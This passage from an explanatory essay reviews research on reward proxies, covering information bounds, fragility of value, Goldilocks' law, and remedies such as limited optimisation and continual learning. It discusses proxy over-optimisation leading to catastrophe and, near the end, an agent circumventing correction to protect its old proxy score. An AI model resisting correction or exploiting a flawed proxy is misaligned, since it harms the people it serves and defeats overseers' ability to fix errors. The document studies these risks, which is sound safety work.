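| 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million bits (0.29 megabytes) |
| One in a million | One in a million | 9.0 million bits (1.1 megabytes) |
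| 0.01 | One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits (290 gigabytes) |

Human comparisons could in principle supply enough information for a proxy that needs 2.3 million bits. Each choice between two responses provides at most one bit, and Meta used 2.9 million comparisons for Llama 2. A proxy with enough information can still be unsafe, though, because the information may be about the wrong outcomes.

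Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far greater. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL factor depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to identify a safe one on a list shared by the designer and the agent, even if each entry is a terabyte long. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte, q would have to be smaller than 2 to the power of minus ten trillion. Safe outcomes might be that rare, just as random pixels almost never form a picture, but nobody has estimated q or p for any real system.

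The uninformed level has another problem. In their later work on defining catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues reject a similar reference value, the true reward achieved by a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal. This value marks catastrophe only if such an agent would do great harm, and whether it would depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious.

### Whether information about one outcome applies to others

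The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the reward of any other, even one that differs by a single keystroke. Real reward models would be useless if this were true, but in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, using the proxies raised the gold score even though every test response was new to them.

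Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, which divides the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards in different cells are independent. A cell's attainability is the highest probability of reaching any outcome in it. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

How much this helps depends on whether similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach the cell 63% of the time, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. If they are always attainable together, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound does not change. Marklund and colleagues consider the second assumption natural, at least as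 an approximation, and conclude that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. But similar outcomes often differ in details that the agent cannot control, such as the exact second at which a message arrives, so an agent that cannot bring about one outcome may still easily achieve another that is just as good.

Some cells may be reachable in every environment. One candidate is the set of all courses of events in which the agent immediately switches itself off. A proxy that rewarded only this would take very little information to specify. It would be useless but safe, provided the agent did not take drastic steps to stay off.

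The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are independent of what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues argue, in defining the orthogonal value, that the world already suits people better than a random state would. They do not apply this point to the theorem, but if it is right, the assumption is doubtful. If easily reachable futures are better than average, a proxy could exploit this with very little information, for example by penalising unnecessary changes compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, as research on avoiding side effects proposes. Such a penalty does not require a list of everything people value, but it also discourages beneficial changes.

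### The case for learned values and the reply

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue the opposite in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which Marklund and colleagues cite as an example of disagreement about the risk. Belrose and Pope reason that human values cannot be very complex, because almost everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. They also expect future systems to learn these values long before acquiring dangerous abilities, because language models already make moral judgements that mostly agree with common sense.

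If they are right, the assumption of independent rewards fails badly. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of 1,000 features that the agent already understands. Specifying each weight to 32 bits takes 32,000 bits, regardless of how many outcomes there are or how rarely each is attainable. The designer would not need a contingency plan, because the agent could calculate any outcome's value from its features.

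The main reply is that agreement in ordinary cases is not enough when an optimiser searches for extreme ones. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate a proxy must be to rule out the worst result, in which unlimited optimisation drives the true reward to its minimum. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. The four possible settings have true rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. If the proxy scores the first three correctly but gives the crash a 1, an agent that optimises it will always choose the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a single error can have the same effect. If no setting has the highest possible true reward of 1, a limit on the share of errors excludes such proxies only if it allows no errors at all.

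If people regard many states as perfect, more errors are tolerable. When 99 of 1,000 states are perfect, a proxy has to be wrong about at least 100 states before every way of maximising it leads to the worst one. But Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, no accuracy test of this kind is strict enough. No matter how small the permitted error is or how rarely the proxy may exceed it, a proxy with a spike at the worst state can pass the test if the spike is thin enough.

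A proxy that includes everything people value can also be unsafe, because it can still get the trade-offs wrong. Suppose the true reward is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, where the attributes a and b are non-negative and a² + b² is at most 1. Maximising the proxy gives a true reward of 1.79, compared with a possible 2.24. A proxy with more extreme trade-offs, but still increasing in both attributes, could lead to a = 0 and b = 1, where the true reward is only 1. The general theorem is that a proxy that increases in every attribute can lead to any state in which no attribute could increase without another decreasing. The largest possible loss therefore depends on the worst of these states, and it may be moderate.

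These theorems prove only that dangerous proxies exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spiked proxy is not very natural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, which would make thin spikes unlikely. But *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, points out that simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, which can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes. The post adds that limiting the error in every state would exclude the worst proxies, but that such a limit is infeasible to guarantee.

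However, a proxy can be harmful without being strange. In the earlier three-state example by Marklund and colleagues, a proxy that rewarded a means as if it were an end led to the worst possible policy, and training can produce this kind of error even with unlimited data. The case for learned values is therefore stronger when it rests on a model's understanding of people than when it rests on the reward that a standard training method infers from their choices. Neither side has shown how often such errors would occur in systems far more capable than today's.

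### Goldilocks' law

If the designer cannot supply enough information, a weaker optimiser can still use what there is. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They start by choosing at random among the uninformed policies with the highest expected true reward. They then shift probability towards policies with higher proxy rewards, with a KL penalty for moving away from this initial distribution. The strength of optimisation, λ, is the inverse of the KL coefficient used earlier.

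There is a proof that, for any amount of information K > 0, some proxy with at most K bits and some λ > 0 together beat the best uninformed policy. The proof requires only that the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite and that the starting policies are not all certain to be equally good.

The proof uses a proxy that is almost entirely noise, r̂ = ηr + w, where η is a small positive number and w is independent normal noise. When λ is close to zero, the change in true reward is approximately

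λ × covariance of the policies' proxy and true rewards.

The noise averages out of this covariance, leaving η times the variance of the policies' true rewards, which is positive unless all the policies are equally good. Reducing η can make the proxy arbitrarily uninformative, but it does not make the average gain negative.

Suppose each of a million policies leads to a different outcome. Half of the outcomes are worth 1 and half are worth −1, and the designer does not know which policies lead to the good ones. With η = 0.001 and noise of variance 1, the proxy contains at most 0.72 bits about the true reward of all the outcomes together. Weak optimisation raises the true reward by about 0.001λ on average. But in about 16% of noise draws, the proxy correlates negatively with the true reward, and even the weakest optimisation lowers the true reward.

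The theorem proves that a suitable proxy and strength exist, but it does not show how to find them or how far λ can rise before the true reward falls. The proxy is built from the true reward, which developers do not have, and the gain may be tiny. In the medical example, a KL coefficient of 2 raised the true reward and a coefficient of 1 lowered it, but developers could tell this only if they knew how bad response C was.

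### Limiting capability or continuing to learn

One of the two remedies Marklund and colleagues propose is to limit capability, either by keeping the policy close to a base policy or by stopping training early. They interpret both methods as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. But these limits also reduce what the agent can achieve, including the discoveries that made rewarding outcomes attractive. Cross and colleagues also favour limited optimisation and suggest quantilisers, which they think people could more easily redirect after discovering an error.

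The other remedy is to keep learning what people want while the agent operates. The designer can comment on its behaviour, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about preferences from the environment. In the toy case, this would cut the information the designer must provide from 2.3 million bits to 2.3, because the designer can wait until the environment has picked one of the million groups and provide information only about that one.

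For this to work, the agent has to ask before it does anything irreversible, people have to be able to judge the outcomes it describes, and the agent has to accept their answers. Cross and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise a fixed utility might try to circumvent a correction, since the correction would lower its score under the old proxy. Marklund and colleagues have not proved that continual learning prevents catastrophe, and they leave to future research the question of when it would.
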